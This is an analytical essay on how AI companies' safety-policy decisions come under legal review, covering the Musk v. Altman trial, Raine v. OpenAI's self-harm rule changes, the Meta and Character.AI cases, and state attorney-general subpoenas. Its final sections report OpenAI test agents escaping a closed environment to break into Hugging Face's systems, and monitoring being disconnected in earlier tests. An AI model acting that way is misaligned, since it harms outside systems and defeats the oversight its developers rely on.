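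On 18 May, nine jurors took less than two hours to find unanimously that Musk had sued too late. They had heard 11 days of live testimony from more than 20 witnesses, according to Local News Matters' *The jury leaves us hanging*. The cutoffs for his claims were two and three years before he filed, according to The Ringer (2026), and his own old posts and emails suggested that he had felt cheated well before then. The verdict was advisory, so Judge Gonzalez Rogers could have rejected it, but she adopted it at once and dismissed the claims. Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026) reports that the jurors never got past the first question on their form. No court has therefore ruled on whether OpenAI broke its founding promises or whether the witnesses who described skipped safety reviews were right.

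Musk announced that he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and neighbouring states. Swift (2026), in *Following OpenAI win over Musk, doubts remain about antitrust claims*, reported on 26 May that his lawyers were preparing for the appeal and a possible second trial phase on separate antitrust claims. The appeal looks difficult. Goldman (2026), in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, reports that Gonzalez Rogers said the timing of Musk's claims is a question of fact and substantial evidence supported the jury's answer. The appeal would also concern that timing, so a court would return to OpenAI's safety reviews only if Musk won and the case came back for another trial.

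### What people wrote at the time

The public had unusually good access to the evidence. *Pretrial Order No. 1* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, required the lawyers to publish every admitted exhibit by 3 p.m. each day. From 4 May, the court also streamed live audio of the trial.

The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026) describes 83 exhibits from the first three days of releases. They include tax returns, donation receipts, an office lease and a photograph of the head of Nvidia delivering a computer. None of them records a decision about whether a particular model was safe to release. The selection is skewed, because Musk was the first witness and his dealings with OpenAI mostly ended before it had a major product. But the later exhibits don't seem to have been much different. Two weeks into the testimony, Bloomberg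 Law's *Musk v. Altman Comes Down to Credibility* (2026) still reported no smoking-gun document.

A few of the early emails concern safety. In October 2015 Altman suggested that he and Musk should be the first members of a "Safety Board", which would act as a "second key" for releasing anything dangerous. A month later he planned to write into the new lab's bylaws that any technology that might endanger humanity would need the board's consent before release, and to mention this in the researchers' employment contracts. These emails are good evidence that the founders wanted a check on releases before they had anything to release, but they cannot show whether anyone at OpenAI respected such a check seven or eight years later.

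An exchange from January 2016 comes closer to a reasoned record of a policy change. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had written to Musk that publishing AI openly was dangerous. Ilya Sutskever, who became OpenAI's chief scientist, told Musk and Altman that it would make sense to be less open as the lab got closer to building AI. He added that sharing everything was the right strategy for the time being because it helped with recruitment. Musk replied "Yup." The exchange was written at the time of the decision, gives a reason, and identifies who agreed. It also shows that recruitment was one reason for OpenAI's openness, which the company was unlikely to put in a press release.

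Brockman's private journal is the most candid of the documents, since he wrote it only for himself. In November 2017 he worried that telling Musk the founders were committed to the nonprofit would have been a lie if they converted to a for-profit company three months later. OpenAI replied that Musk's lawyers had quoted the journal selectively. The passage is very important to the dispute over what the founders promised Musk, but it has little bearing on how OpenAI later tested its models.

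Sutskever wrote his memo in 2023, shortly before OpenAI's board briefly fired Altman that November. In an October 2025 deposition, he said he had written 52 pages for the board's independent members, accusing Altman of a consistent pattern of lying. He sent the memo as a disappearing email because he was afraid it would leak. Much of his evidence was screenshots from Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer. Helen Toner, a board member at the time, testified that Murati and Sutskever provided the documentation behind the firing, according to *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster*.

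The memo is valuable as a record because Sutskever wrote it at the time, named the person he was complaining about, and sent it to people who could act on it. But he was making a case for removing Altman, and Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* reports that Sutskever had been considering his concerns about Altman's leadership for about a year. A reviewer who wanted to know why OpenAI had skipped a safety review would also need evidence from the people who skipped it. Sutskever chose to send the memo as a disappearing email, which suggests how easily the best document in a case could be lost before anyone sues.

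### What witnesses remembered

Most of the evidence about safety reviews was sworn testimony about events from years earlier. Rosie Campbell, who testified on 7 May, had worked on OpenAI's AGI readiness team, which studied the risks of artificial general intelligence (AI that matches or surpasses people at most tasks). TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* reports her account of how Microsoft released a version of GPT-4 in India, through its Bing search engine, before it had been evaluated by OpenAI's Deployment Safety Board, an internal body that reviewed models before release. Campbell did not think the model was very dangerous, but she objected because the company needed "to set strong precedents as the technology gets more powerful".

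She also described OpenAI's shift from research to products. In 2024 the company dissolved her team, and around the same time it shut down the Superalignment team, which worked on keeping advanced AI under human control. According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), OpenAI offered Campbell's team other jobs, but she saw no opening for the work she wanted to do and left. This is useful evidence about OpenAI's priorities, but it doesn't establish that the company loosened a rule, since a company can disband a team and give its tasks to others, or keep the team and ignore it.

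In a recorded deposition that the jury watched on 6 May, Murati said Altman had told her that OpenAI's legal department had decided a new model did not need to go through the Deployment Safety Board. She testified that this was false (Peters, *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words*, 2026). She had checked with Jason Kwon, the general counsel, and found that what Kwon was saying and what Altman was saying "were not the same thing" (Shopifreaks, *Former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati testifies under oath*, 2026). The model was GPT-4 Turbo, according to a New Yorker report cited in *Ex-OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Testifies About Sam Altman Allegedly Lying to Her*.

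Accounts differ on what happened next. TokenFeed reports that Murati made sure the model went through the safety board anyway, but Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, contended the next day that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review. Both could be true if the board reviewed the model only after release, or reviewed one version and not another, but one account may be wrong. A dated entry in the board's records would settle the matter.

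Tasha McCauley, another former director, said in her recorded deposition that "we had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us". The nonprofit's board existed to oversee the for-profit company, and it relied on Altman for information. TechCrunch reports that Altman had not told the board about the decision to launch ChatGPT publicly, and it also describes the India release as one of the red flags that led to his firing. If this is right, the people with the most authority to enforce OpenAI's safety rules could not rely on being told when someone broke them. An outsider who later read the board's minutes would not find the violations that the board was never told about.

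Molo also called David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School and an expert on running nonprofits. Molo asked him to assume that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a review and had falsely told others that none was needed. Schizer answered that a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. His view of why procedures matter is sensible and fits the Supreme Court's approach in the airbag case. But Schizer had no knowledge of the facts, so his answer applies to Altman only if Molo's assumptions were true, which the jury never decided.

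### OpenAI's defence of its safety work

OpenAI disputed the claim that it had given up on safety for money. Altman testified that a for-profit structure was the only way to raise enough to develop safe and powerful AI, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). The argument is worth taking seriously because testing and studying the largest models requires a great deal of computing power. A nonprofit without enough money might have had good safety rules but no advanced models to apply them to.

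The company's lawyers pursued this point with Campbell. TechCrunch reported that she acknowledged OpenAI probably needed significant funding to reach its goal of building AGI, but said that building it without the right safety measures would not fit the mission she had joined. The Mendocino Voice reported her saying that computing power was necessary for commercial products but "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission". These reports of the same cross-examination give different impressions of how much she conceded, which is a reason to prefer a transcript, or ideally a document, over a summary of testimony.

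She also conceded that, in her "speculative opinion", OpenAI's approach to safety was better than that of xAI, the AI company Musk founded. The concession hurt Musk, who had presented himself to the jury as a defender of AI safety. It is less relevant to whether OpenAI followed its own procedures, because a company with the better approach can still skip a review.

OpenAI also publishes evaluations of its models and a safety framework. These give outsiders something to compare its conduct against, and a company that wanted to abandon safety altogether would probably not publish them. But they contain only the rules and results that OpenAI chose to release, whereas Campbell and Murati described occasions when someone bypassed the rules or tried to. The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework appeared only in December 2023, after both episodes.

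The defence also made a broader argument about Musk's motives. According to Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026), it argued that he had been happy with a for-profit OpenAI when he thought he could control it. The 2017 emails offer considerable support for this. In one, Musk wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company". The emails are a reason to doubt Musk's account of himself, but not Campbell's or Murati's accounts.

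### Applying the five tests to the India release

The India release is a good example because it involved a specific model, a review that was supposed to come first, and a witness willing to talk about it under oath. Comparing versions of a published policy would not have revealed it.

TechCrunch's report places the release before Altman's firing on 17 November 2023. Campbell testified on 7 May 2026, so at least two years and five months had passed. The gap was probably longer. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told The New York Times in June 2024 that Microsoft had begun the test in 2022, and a March 2025 Wall Street Journal account of Altman's firing put the test in the winter of 2022. If it took place in December 2022, the gap was about three years and five months.

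Her evidence therefore fails the requirement that a record be made at the time. She may well remember the events accurately, and she faced cross-examination, which the writer of a memo does not. But people tend to remember the outline of an event and forget the details that would matter here, such as who sent which message on which day.

The record is also far from complete. Campbell could offer only one employee's account of the incident. A complete record would contain the safety board's rule about which releases needed its approval, the messages between OpenAI and Microsoft before the launch, any test results, and whatever the board wrote when it found out.

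The most important gap is that Campbell didn't explain why the review was missing, only why its absence mattered to her. Microsoft might have considered a limited test in one country too small to count as a release. Someone at OpenAI might have given permission informally. Or perhaps nobody thought about the board until afterwards. The first explanation would call for a clearer rule, the second for a limit on who can grant exceptions, and the third for a technical or contractual block. Without knowing which is true, a reviewer can't say whether OpenAI loosened its policy or Microsoft broke it.

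The testimony also does not identify who made the decision. "Microsoft deployed it" refers to a company with more than 200,000 employees. Press accounts describe the safety board as a joint body of Microsoft and OpenAI, so each company could have expected the other to ask for approval, which makes responsibility harder to assign.

Finally, the evidence came too late. OpenAI released GPT-4 to the public in March 2023, perhaps three months after the test in India. A reviewer who wanted to insist on a proper evaluation would have had to learn of the problem before the release. By the time of the trial, OpenAI had replaced GPT-4 several times and dissolved Campbell's team. The trial added a useful sworn account, but the basic facts were already public because Kokotajlo had described the incident to a newspaper almost two years before Campbell testified.

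The record is somewhat better for the GPT-4 Turbo episode. Murati testified that Altman said no review was necessary because, he said, the lawyers had decided it. If her account is right, that reason was false when he gave it, much as the Secretary of Commerce's official reason for the census question was contrived. But her testimony also shows that the reasons for a safety decision can be hard to learn when it passes through lawyers. In the quoted testimony, she said that Kwon's account differed from Altman's but did not say what Kwon had advised. She may simply have remembered it that way, or her lawyers may have been careful to avoid disclosing legal advice. Either way, the public knows that the stated reason was disputed but still does not know Kwon's reasoning about when the safety board had to review a model.

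### Why the case was mostly about founders and money

Little of this is the fault of the lawyers or the judge. To win, Musk had to prove that he gave money on certain terms, that OpenAI's leaders broke them, and that he sued in time. Emails from 2015 to 2018 were the obvious place to look for the terms. Bank transfers and share tables were relevant to who had gained and how much. Because of the timing question, what Musk knew became a central issue, so the exhibits include a 2018 term sheet that Altman sent him, a 2020 post in which he called OpenAI "essentially captured by Microsoft" and a 2022 text calling its $20 billion valuation a "bait and switch".

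Safety entered the case because it was part of the mission that Musk said OpenAI had abandoned. In his closing argument, Molo accused Altman and Brockman of enriching themselves while failing to share their technology openly or prioritise AI safety, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI*. To support that accusation, he needed only to show neglect, such as a skipped review, and a good explanation for skipping it could only have weakened his case. OpenAI had little reason to give the explanation either, because it could win, and did, on the grounds that Musk had sued too late, without having to defend any of its releases.

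The treatment of Microsoft shows how narrow the inquiry was. Microsoft, which had launched the model in India, was a defendant and had eight hours to present its case. But Musk's claim against Microsoft was that its investments had helped OpenAI's leaders betray the charity, and a launch in one country had almost nothing to do with that. Schizer, the witness who spoke most firmly about following safety rules, testified at length about what the nonprofit gave up in its deals with Microsoft, but he could not give opinions on Microsoft's own conduct. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Pretrial Order No. 2* (2026) barred such opinions after Musk's side accepted that they were outside Schizer's expert report.

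The same order also limited what Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, could say about safety when testifying for Musk. Gonzalez Rogers allowed him to discuss the power of AI, its risks and the incentives to build it despite them. She excluded his opinion that unaddressed risks could become catastrophic, to the extent that it relied on other people's estimates of the chance of human extinction. Russell was the only AI safety expert whose evidence the order considered, and he had offered no opinion on OpenAI's specific safety practices. She held that his evidence was relevant without one, so he could help the jury understand why safety mattered but not whether OpenAI had practised it.

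She also kept out posts that a former OpenAI executive made on 17 May 2024 about his reasons for leaving. The executive was evidently Jan Leike, who had co-led the Superalignment team and wrote that day that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products". The posts were hearsay, meaning out-of-court statements offered to prove that their contents are true, and Musk had no other relevant use for them. The Wall Street Journal article about Altman's firing was hearsay too. Gonzalez Rogers barred jurors from seeing the findings of WilmerHale, the law firm OpenAI had hired to investigate the firing, because she wanted to avoid a "mini-trial" on the investigation. Witnesses could say only that the company had consulted lawyers.

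These rulings seem fair to the parties. Lawyers can't cross-examine an article, and OpenAI should not get credit for a favourable investigation whose methods nobody can test. But if a federal agency had considered a departing official's complaint, a newspaper investigation and a law firm's report before relaxing a rule, all three would normally belong in the administrative record, and a court would want to know how the agency had assessed them. The rules of evidence that protect a jury from unreliable material also remove documents that would help a reviewer understand what the company knew.

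Time was also short. Musk and the OpenAI defendants each had 24 hours to present their case on liability, including opening and closing arguments, and had to cover more than a decade of history. Their lawyers had little reason to spend many of those hours establishing why one model did not go through a particular review.

### How others used the evidence

People outside a lawsuit can use its evidence even if that evidence doesn't win the case. On 6 May 2026, during the trial, a coalition of more than 50 labour, philanthropic and civic groups wrote to California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, who had allowed OpenAI's 2025 restructuring to proceed under an agreement with his office. Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026) summarises the letter. The coalition cited the trial as evidence that OpenAI's leaders had judged its governance by what they stood to gain personally,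 and that the company might not have accounted for all of the nonprofit's assets. It also pointed to texts between Altman and two Microsoft executives, Satya Nadella and Kevin Scott, which it said raised serious questions about whether Microsoft had hand-picked OpenAI's board.

The coalition asked Bonta to commission an independent valuation of the nonprofit's assets before OpenAI sells shares to the public, and to examine whether the foundation's governance and its compliance with the agreement are enough to prevent conflicts of interest. Both requests are reasonable uses of the trial record. Neither depends on Musk winning, because the time limit that defeated him concerned his own claims, and Bonta has separate responsibilities for charitable assets.

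The letter's three listed concerns are about personal gain, missing assets and the board's independence. It doesn't list skipped safety reviews, partly because the groups sent it on the day the jury saw Murati's deposition, a day before Campbell testified. But the trial also produced much stronger documents about money than about safety. A later letter could have asked Bonta to find out what happened with the India release, but it would have had little evidence beyond Campbell's testimony and the earlier press reports.

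## Injury lawsuits that challenge loosened chatbot rules

*Raine v. OpenAI* is probably the closest a court has come to reviewing a loosened safety policy, because the plaintiffs blame a death partly on two changes to ChatGPT's published rules. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025 after months of talking to ChatGPT about his distress. His parents sued OpenAI and Altman in San Francisco Superior Court that August, alleging that the company had rushed out GPT-4o, the model he used, without enough testing.

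In October the family's lawyers added the rule changes to the lawsuit in Edelson PC's *First Amended Complaint*. *News Alert* (2025), a press summary of the amended complaint, described the case as shifting "from reckless indifference to intentional misconduct". To prove intent, the family needs to know why OpenAI changed the rules, which is also what a court would ask an agency that changed its own.

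### The two changes and the alleged motive

The family's argument starts with guidelines dated July 2022, which listed self-harm among several kinds of inappropriate content and called for "a refusal such as 'I can't answer that.'"

On 8 May 2024, five days before launching GPT-4o, OpenAI published the first Model Spec, its rulebook for how its models should behave. Under the passage that Edelson PC quotes, the assistant should let people "feel heard and understood", suggest they seek help and point them to crisis services. It also "should not change or quit the conversation". OpenAI revised the Model Spec on 12 February 2025. The family alleges that this revision removed suicide and self-harm from the list of disallowed content and moved them to a section that only asked for extra care.

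The plaintiffs infer that OpenAI wanted people to spend more time with ChatGPT, and that refusals got in the way. Their evidence is mostly timing. They allege that Altman brought the GPT-4o launch forward to beat a Google event by one day, and that OpenAI's valuation rose from $86 billion to $300 billion in under a year. They also say that Adam went from a few dozen chats a day in January 2025 to more than 300 a day by April.

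The timing is consistent with their theory, but a teenager whose condition was getting worse might have used the chatbot more under any rules. A new rule also doesn't immediately change a model that people already use, and OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) acknowledges that training may lag behind updates to the Model Spec. Only internal records could show whether OpenAI retrained GPT-4o on the February rules before April.

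### Comparing the complaint with the published rules

The family alleges that the old rule required ChatGPT to refuse any discussion of suicide or self-harm, but the rule's text was narrower. The guidelines defined the forbidden category as "content that promotes, encourages, or depicts acts of self-harm". That clearly covers a request for a story glorifying suicide, but may not cover a teenager who writes that life feels pointless.

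The guidelines were also written for human reviewers, who used them to rate possible answers during training, according to OpenAI's *How should AI systems behave, and who should decide?* (2023). OpenAI published only a portion of them, on political and controversial topics, and the rest may have contained separate advice about users in distress. Fortune (2023) reported that OpenAI had updated the guidelines in December 2022, so the claim that one refusal rule stayed in force until May 2024 needs more support than an excerpt from a single version.

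The date of the first change is uncertain too. OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024) described the document as a first draft that reflected "existing documentation that we've used at OpenAI", so staff may have dropped the flat refusal before May 2024. That would weaken the link to the GPT-4o launch, but it would also mean that the company loosened a safety rule without telling the public.

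The complaint and the published text differ most on the February 2025 revision. The list of disallowed content does omit self-harm, but OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) has a separate rule that the assistant "must not encourage or enable self-harm". OpenAI classed this as a platform-level rule, so users and developers could not override it. In the accompanying example, the assistant declines to give a user harmful information and offers crisis resources instead.

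Edelson PC acknowledges the ban but argues that OpenAI knew the ban failed in long conversations. The *News Alert* goes further and claims that ChatGPT could help a suicidal user as long as death was not imminent, which contradicts the published rule.

It is also hard to tell what OpenAI removed in February. OpenAI's summary of the May 2024 version listed six rules, none of which mentioned self-harm by name. The complaint dates the end of the refusal rule to May 2024 in one passage and to February 2025 in another.

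The family has a stronger argument about the instruction to stay in the conversation. By February 2025, OpenAI was telling the assistant to "never change or quit the conversation". The purpose seems to have been to avoid abandoning someone in distress, since in one of OpenAI's examples of a bad answer, the assistant says it is uncomfortable and changes the subject. The instruction also ranked below the ban on enabling self-harm, and a model can refuse to give dangerous information and still keep talking. The complaint therefore overstates the problem when it calls the two rules an "unresolvable contradiction".

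Still, the instruction made no exception for a conversation that had itself become dangerous. In September 2025, according to the complaint, a group of clinicians recommended that ChatGPT respond to suicidal thoughts by saying it isn't human and directing the user to a trusted person or a crisis line. This differs from both the bare refusal of 2022 and the open-ended conversation of 2024. A reviewer would want to know whether anyone at OpenAI had considered a similar response.

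### What the family still needs from OpenAI's files

Public documents show roughly what changed, but not who approved it. The complaint names ten "John Doe" employees as defendants, because California lets plaintiffs sue people they can't yet identify and add their names later. The family alleges that these employees cut short the safety tests for GPT-4o, overruled colleagues who wanted to delay the launch, or put engagement ahead of suicide prevention. The family infers that somebody did these things but can't yet say who. The complaint's most specific allegation against Altman is that he refused safety staff more time to test GPT-4o, which is a different decision from rewriting the self-harm rules.

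OpenAI has since described how it changes the Model Spec. It says any employee can comment or propose changes, dozens of people have written parts of the text, and "a broad set of cross-functional stakeholders" approves final updates. The description names nobody, and OpenAI published it almost two years after the first change. But this process should have produced drafts, comments and approvals, which the family's lawyers can ask for.

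The evidence behind the decisions is also missing. The complaint alleges that OpenAI's internal data showed a sharp rise in mental-health crises after May 2024. It alleges this "on information and belief", a phrase lawyers use for things they think are true but can't yet prove. A report showing such a rise would probably be the most important document in the case if the people who approved the February revision had read it.

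The complaint cites later test results from a report that OpenAI published with GPT-5 in August 2025. GPT-4o scored 100% on handling requests for self-harm instructions when testers sent a single message, but only 73.5% when they held a longer conversation. The family infers that OpenAI had relied on single-message tests before launching GPT-4o. The figures are good evidence that GPT-4o had a weakness, but they don't show when OpenAI discovered it.

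The complaint quotes staff who thought the GPT-4o launch was rushed, including a member of the team that tests for catastrophic risks, who called the process "squeezed". Their objections concern the testing schedule. Someone may also have objected to the new self-harm wording, but the family would need internal messages or testimony to prove it.

### OpenAI's reasons and its defence

OpenAI gave public reasons for both versions of the Model Spec, but not for the wording on self-harm. In May 2024 it said it wanted people to be able to understand and discuss its choices, and it invited comments for two weeks. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) attributes the February revision to outside feedback, the company's own research and a commitment to letting people explore ideas "without arbitrary restrictions". OpenAI's pilot studies with about 1,000 people also informed some of the changes.

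A car-safety regulator that offered only general reasons like these for dropping a specific protection would probably lose in court. There may well be a good reason for OpenAI's change, since replying "I can't answer that" to a suicidal teenager may leave him feeling more alone. Under the *Chenery* rule, a court could not uphold an agency's decision for that reason unless the agency had relied on it, but OpenAI can offer it to a jury for the first time at trial.

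In November 2025, OpenAI mainly disputed what caused Adam's death. It argued that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had described having suicidal thoughts for years before he used it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). TechSpot reports that OpenAI also blamed his "misuse" of the product, since its terms prohibit asking for advice about self-harm.

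Whether ChatGPT caused the death is a serious question, and a jury will need to see the full conversations to answer it. But more than 100 suggestions to seek help are compatible with the family's account that the chatbot offered help and then continued a harmful conversation. The misuse argument is less convincing, because OpenAI's rulebook covered how the model should treat suicidal users, so the company plainly expected to have them. Neither argument explains why OpenAI changed the rules, and the company may never have to explain it if the jury finds that ChatGPT did not cause the death.

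The conversations may become public before any internal documents do. OpenAI accused the family of quoting them selectively and filed the transcripts under seal. In December 2025 it updated *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) to say that the family had chosen to keep only some of the transcripts sealed. A year later, in the Tumbler Ridge cases, OpenAI tried and failed to keep a user's conversations entirely secret.

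### Coordination and delay

Other plaintiffs soon followed the Raines with similar claims about ChatGPT. In November 2025 seven sets of plaintiffs asked California's courts to bring eight cases, including *Raine*, before one judge. Judge Stephen Murphy heard the request on 30 January 2026. The Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026), which he signed four days later, covers twelve cases in what became Judicial Council Coordination Proceeding No. 5431. Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) had reported thirteen cases after the hearing, but Murphy excluded one because he had no proof that that case's lawyers had given proper notice.

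OpenAI supported coordination. Matthew Raine and one other plaintiff opposed it, perhaps because their cases risked waiting for newer ones. Murphy paused all twelve cases until a coordination judge took over. During the stay, nobody could file a discovery motion or ask a judge to throw out a claim, although the two sides still had to negotiate in good faith over discovery already in dispute. If OpenAI had given an incomplete answer about who approved the Model Spec, for example, the Raine family could complain to OpenAI's lawyers but could not ask a judge to order a complete one.

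On 27 February, the court had not yet assigned a coordination judge but expected to do so within days, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026). Lanier Law Firm's *Rachel Lanier Appointed Co-Lead Counsel in California ChatGPT Product Liability Litigation* reports that the proceeding later grew to 19 cases. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that lawyers filed four more private suits in San Francisco on 14 October and expected them to join the proceeding. It also reports that eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI separately that day.

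Murphy's order set no trial date, and none of the coordinated cases appears to have reached trial. In November the families were still finding out whether OpenAI could be held legally responsible, according to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*. Two and a half years after the first rule change, no internal document explaining either change seems to have become public. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, the month the stay began.

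Coordinating the cases may still produce a better record in the end. In a memorandum filed in the Superior Court of California, plaintiffs predict discovery covering terabytes of data and depositions of numerous witnesses. Few families could afford that alone, but many plaintiffs can share the cost and use the same documents. Coordination also makes it harder for OpenAI to keep those documents out of court by settling with one family, although companies facing many similar claims often settle them all together.

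### Emails from Meta and settlements at Character.AI

A case against Meta shows what the Raines hope to find. New Mexico's attorney general sued the company in December 2023 over the sexual exploitation of children on Facebook and Instagram. In late January 2026, days before the trial, a court filing disclosed internal messages about AI companions, chatbots that play a character and can act as a friend or romantic partner. Meta's staff wrote the messages in early 2024, after the suit began.

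Reuters reported that Meta's head of child safety policy had objected in writing to letting adults create romantic companions presented as under 18, and that its global head of safety agreed. According to notes of a February 2024 meeting, Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, wanted looser rules than staff had proposed and preferred to explain them in terms of choice and avoiding censorship. But he wanted to block explicit conversations with younger teenagers, according to another message. In March an employee wrote that colleagues had pushed to let parents switch the chatbots off, but that managers had refused, citing a decision by Zuckerberg.

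These documents are much closer to a reviewable record than anything public in *Raine*. Staff wrote them at the time, the objectors are identifiable, and the notes give at least some of the reasoning. But the cited documents included nothing Zuckerberg wrote himself, so his reasoning comes from other people's summaries. The state's lawyers also chose which messages to quote, and Meta accused them of cherry-picking to create a false picture. A complete file would let a reviewer check that accusation. The public did not see the messages until about two years after the decisions.

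The lawsuits against Character.AI, a company whose users chat with invented characters, revealed far less about internal decisions. Megan Garcia sued it in federal court in Florida in October 2024, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. She also sued Google, which had hired the company's founders and licensed its technology. In May 2025 the judge let most of her claims proceed and declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and with families in Colorado, New York and Texas who had also sued, on terms they did not disclose.

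Outsiders could read the families' complaints, excerpts from the children's conversations and the judge's ruling, but the cases do not appear to have produced any public set of internal emails like Meta's. Character.AI had stopped letting under-18s hold open-ended chats in November 2025, so the suits may well have helped tighten its rules. But the public still doesn't know how the company decided on the earlier, looser ones. The families had every right to settle, and a settlement spares parents a trial about their child's death, but no one involved in settling the cases was responsible for securing a public explanation.

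### A defective design or an unexplained decision

The Raines have to show that a product or a company's carelessness harmed their son, whereas an agency's challengers can win by showing that it never gave an adequate reason for its decision. Under California law, a product's design is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or if its risks outweigh its benefits. Under the second test, once the plaintiffs show that the design caused the injury, the manufacturer has to prove that the benefits outweigh the risks.

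That test does cover some of what a reviewer would want. A jury can consider whether a safer design was feasible, much as the Supreme Court asked why the car-safety regulator had not simply required airbags. If OpenAI could have kept the supportive language and added a rule for ending dangerous conversations, the Raines can argue that it should have. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026) notes that companies sued on such claims can face broad discovery into design decisions, internal testing and risk assessments, even if they win on the law.

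But under this test the court judges the product, not the reasoning behind it. OpenAI could win even if it chose its self-harm rule carelessly, because the rule turned out to do more good than harm, and it could lose even if it had written a careful memo. Unlike an agency's lawyers, OpenAI's can defend the design with research from 2026 that nobody had seen in 2024.

The family's negligence claims depend more on what OpenAI knew and did, and their demand for punitive damages, which are meant to punish rather than compensate, depends on it even more. To win punitive damages from a corporation in California, they need clear and convincing evidence of malice, oppression or fraud, and must show that an officer, director or managing agent took part in the wrongdoing or approved it. That gives their lawyers a strong reason to find out who approved the changes and what those people had read. It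 also leads them to look for the worst motive, while OpenAI's lawyers have little reason to volunteer a more complicated one.

Even if the Raines won completely, their case would leave most of the February 2025 revision unexamined. The revision also contains rules on extremist propaganda, private information and erotica. OpenAI may have loosened some of those for poor reasons too, but documents about them are relevant to the case only if they bear on what happened to Adam. Families also can't bring a product liability claim over a change that has injured nobody.

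## Government subpoenas for AI companies' internal safety records

State attorneys general and some federal agencies can issue investigative subpoenas, which demand a company's internal documents before anyone files a lawsuit and don't require an injured client. In 2026 several governments used this power to ask OpenAI and Anthropic about the safety of their models, and California has accused OpenAI of failing to comply.

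The Code of Alabama's *Discovery of Information* (2023) lets the state's attorney general issue subpoenas "before any action is commenced" to investigate possible violations of the state's deceptive trade practices law. Arizona's attorney general can also require written answers and question people under oath before suing, according to Counsel Stack.

Suppose the invented company had kept advertising four weeks of testing after cutting it to four days. An attorney general who suspected this could demand the researcher's memo in May, months before the teenager was hospitalized and his parents could sue.

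A subpoena can also reach more documents than a discovery request, because an investigator has not yet made a claim that would limit which documents are relevant. In *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), the Supreme Court compared a federal agency to a grand jury, which can investigate "merely on suspicion that the law is being violated". The Court required only that the agency have legal authority for its inquiry, that its demand not be too vague, and that the information be reasonably relevant. Many state courts apply a similar standard. An attorney general investigating the invented company's advertised testing could therefore also ask for the memo about the biological-weapons test.

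Privilege still applies, and a company can refuse to comply. Alabama would then have to seek a court order, so the two sides usually negotiate over what the company will produce. Investigators also tend to keep the results confidential. When the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection and competition agency, compels a company to hand over documents, federal law exempts them from public-records requests. In California, an official who reveals private business information obtained by subpoena commits a misdemeanour, with exceptions such as court testimony.

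### The fifteen-state letter

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got out of a closed test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI did not learn that its agents were responsible until days later, after Hugging Face had detected the intrusion.

On 3 August, fifteen state attorneys general wrote to Altman asking OpenAI to preserve eleven categories of material (Iowa Attorney General's Office, 2026). Most concerned the intrusion, the models involved and similar incidents, but one covered any policy or oversight meant to keep OpenAI's evaluations safe, and another covered staff concerns and recommendations about extra safeguards. The attorneys general warned that if litigation followed, a court could penalise OpenAI for failing to preserve this material. Such a warning makes it harder for a company to argue later that it never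 expected a lawsuit.

The letter did not require OpenAI to hand anything over. It also asked the company to stop the kind of hacking evaluation that had led to the intrusion until it could show that it could control such tests. It demanded that OpenAI not retaliate against anyone there for protected whistleblowing or for reporting unlawful or harmful activities.

The states had only public information. They quoted a Reuters report that monitoring systems had been disconnected in earlier tests. The quoted sentence doesn't make clear whether staff or the models disconnected them, but internal files might. If staff loosened this safeguard to make a test run faster, there may be a message explaining why. If a model did it, the useful documents would be about how OpenAI responded.

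### Alabama's sixteen requests

On 20 August Alabama, which had signed the letter, ordered OpenAI to produce documents. Its subpoena, *Deceptive Trade Practices Act Investigation, Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* (Alabama Attorney General's Office, 2026), gave the company until 14 September to answer sixteen requests. Ten concern the intrusion, the unreleased model involved, and other incidents or warning signs; one concerns hacking evaluations; and five concern safety measures, policies and complaints. The state defined OpenAI to include its board members and several related entities, among them the nonprofit foundation, so the requests cover board papers as well as staff messages.

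If OpenAI complied in full, Alabama would have something close to an administrative record on one subject, how the company keeps its tests safe. Request 14 covers all materials about any policy, procedure or oversight for that purpose, including "concerns about the lack of such policies". The subpoena defines "relating to" broadly enough to include whatever OpenAI relied on in reaching a decision or adopting a policy, which is much the same material a court would expect to see when reviewing an agency's decision.

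The Next Web's *Alabama wants the name of everyone at OpenAI* argues that a request for evidence that a policy is missing is much harder to answer than a request for a policy that exists. That is true if nobody noticed the gap. But if an engineer once wrote "who is supposed to be watching these runs overnight?", a company could find the message with an ordinary search, and it would be the kind of evidence the state wants.

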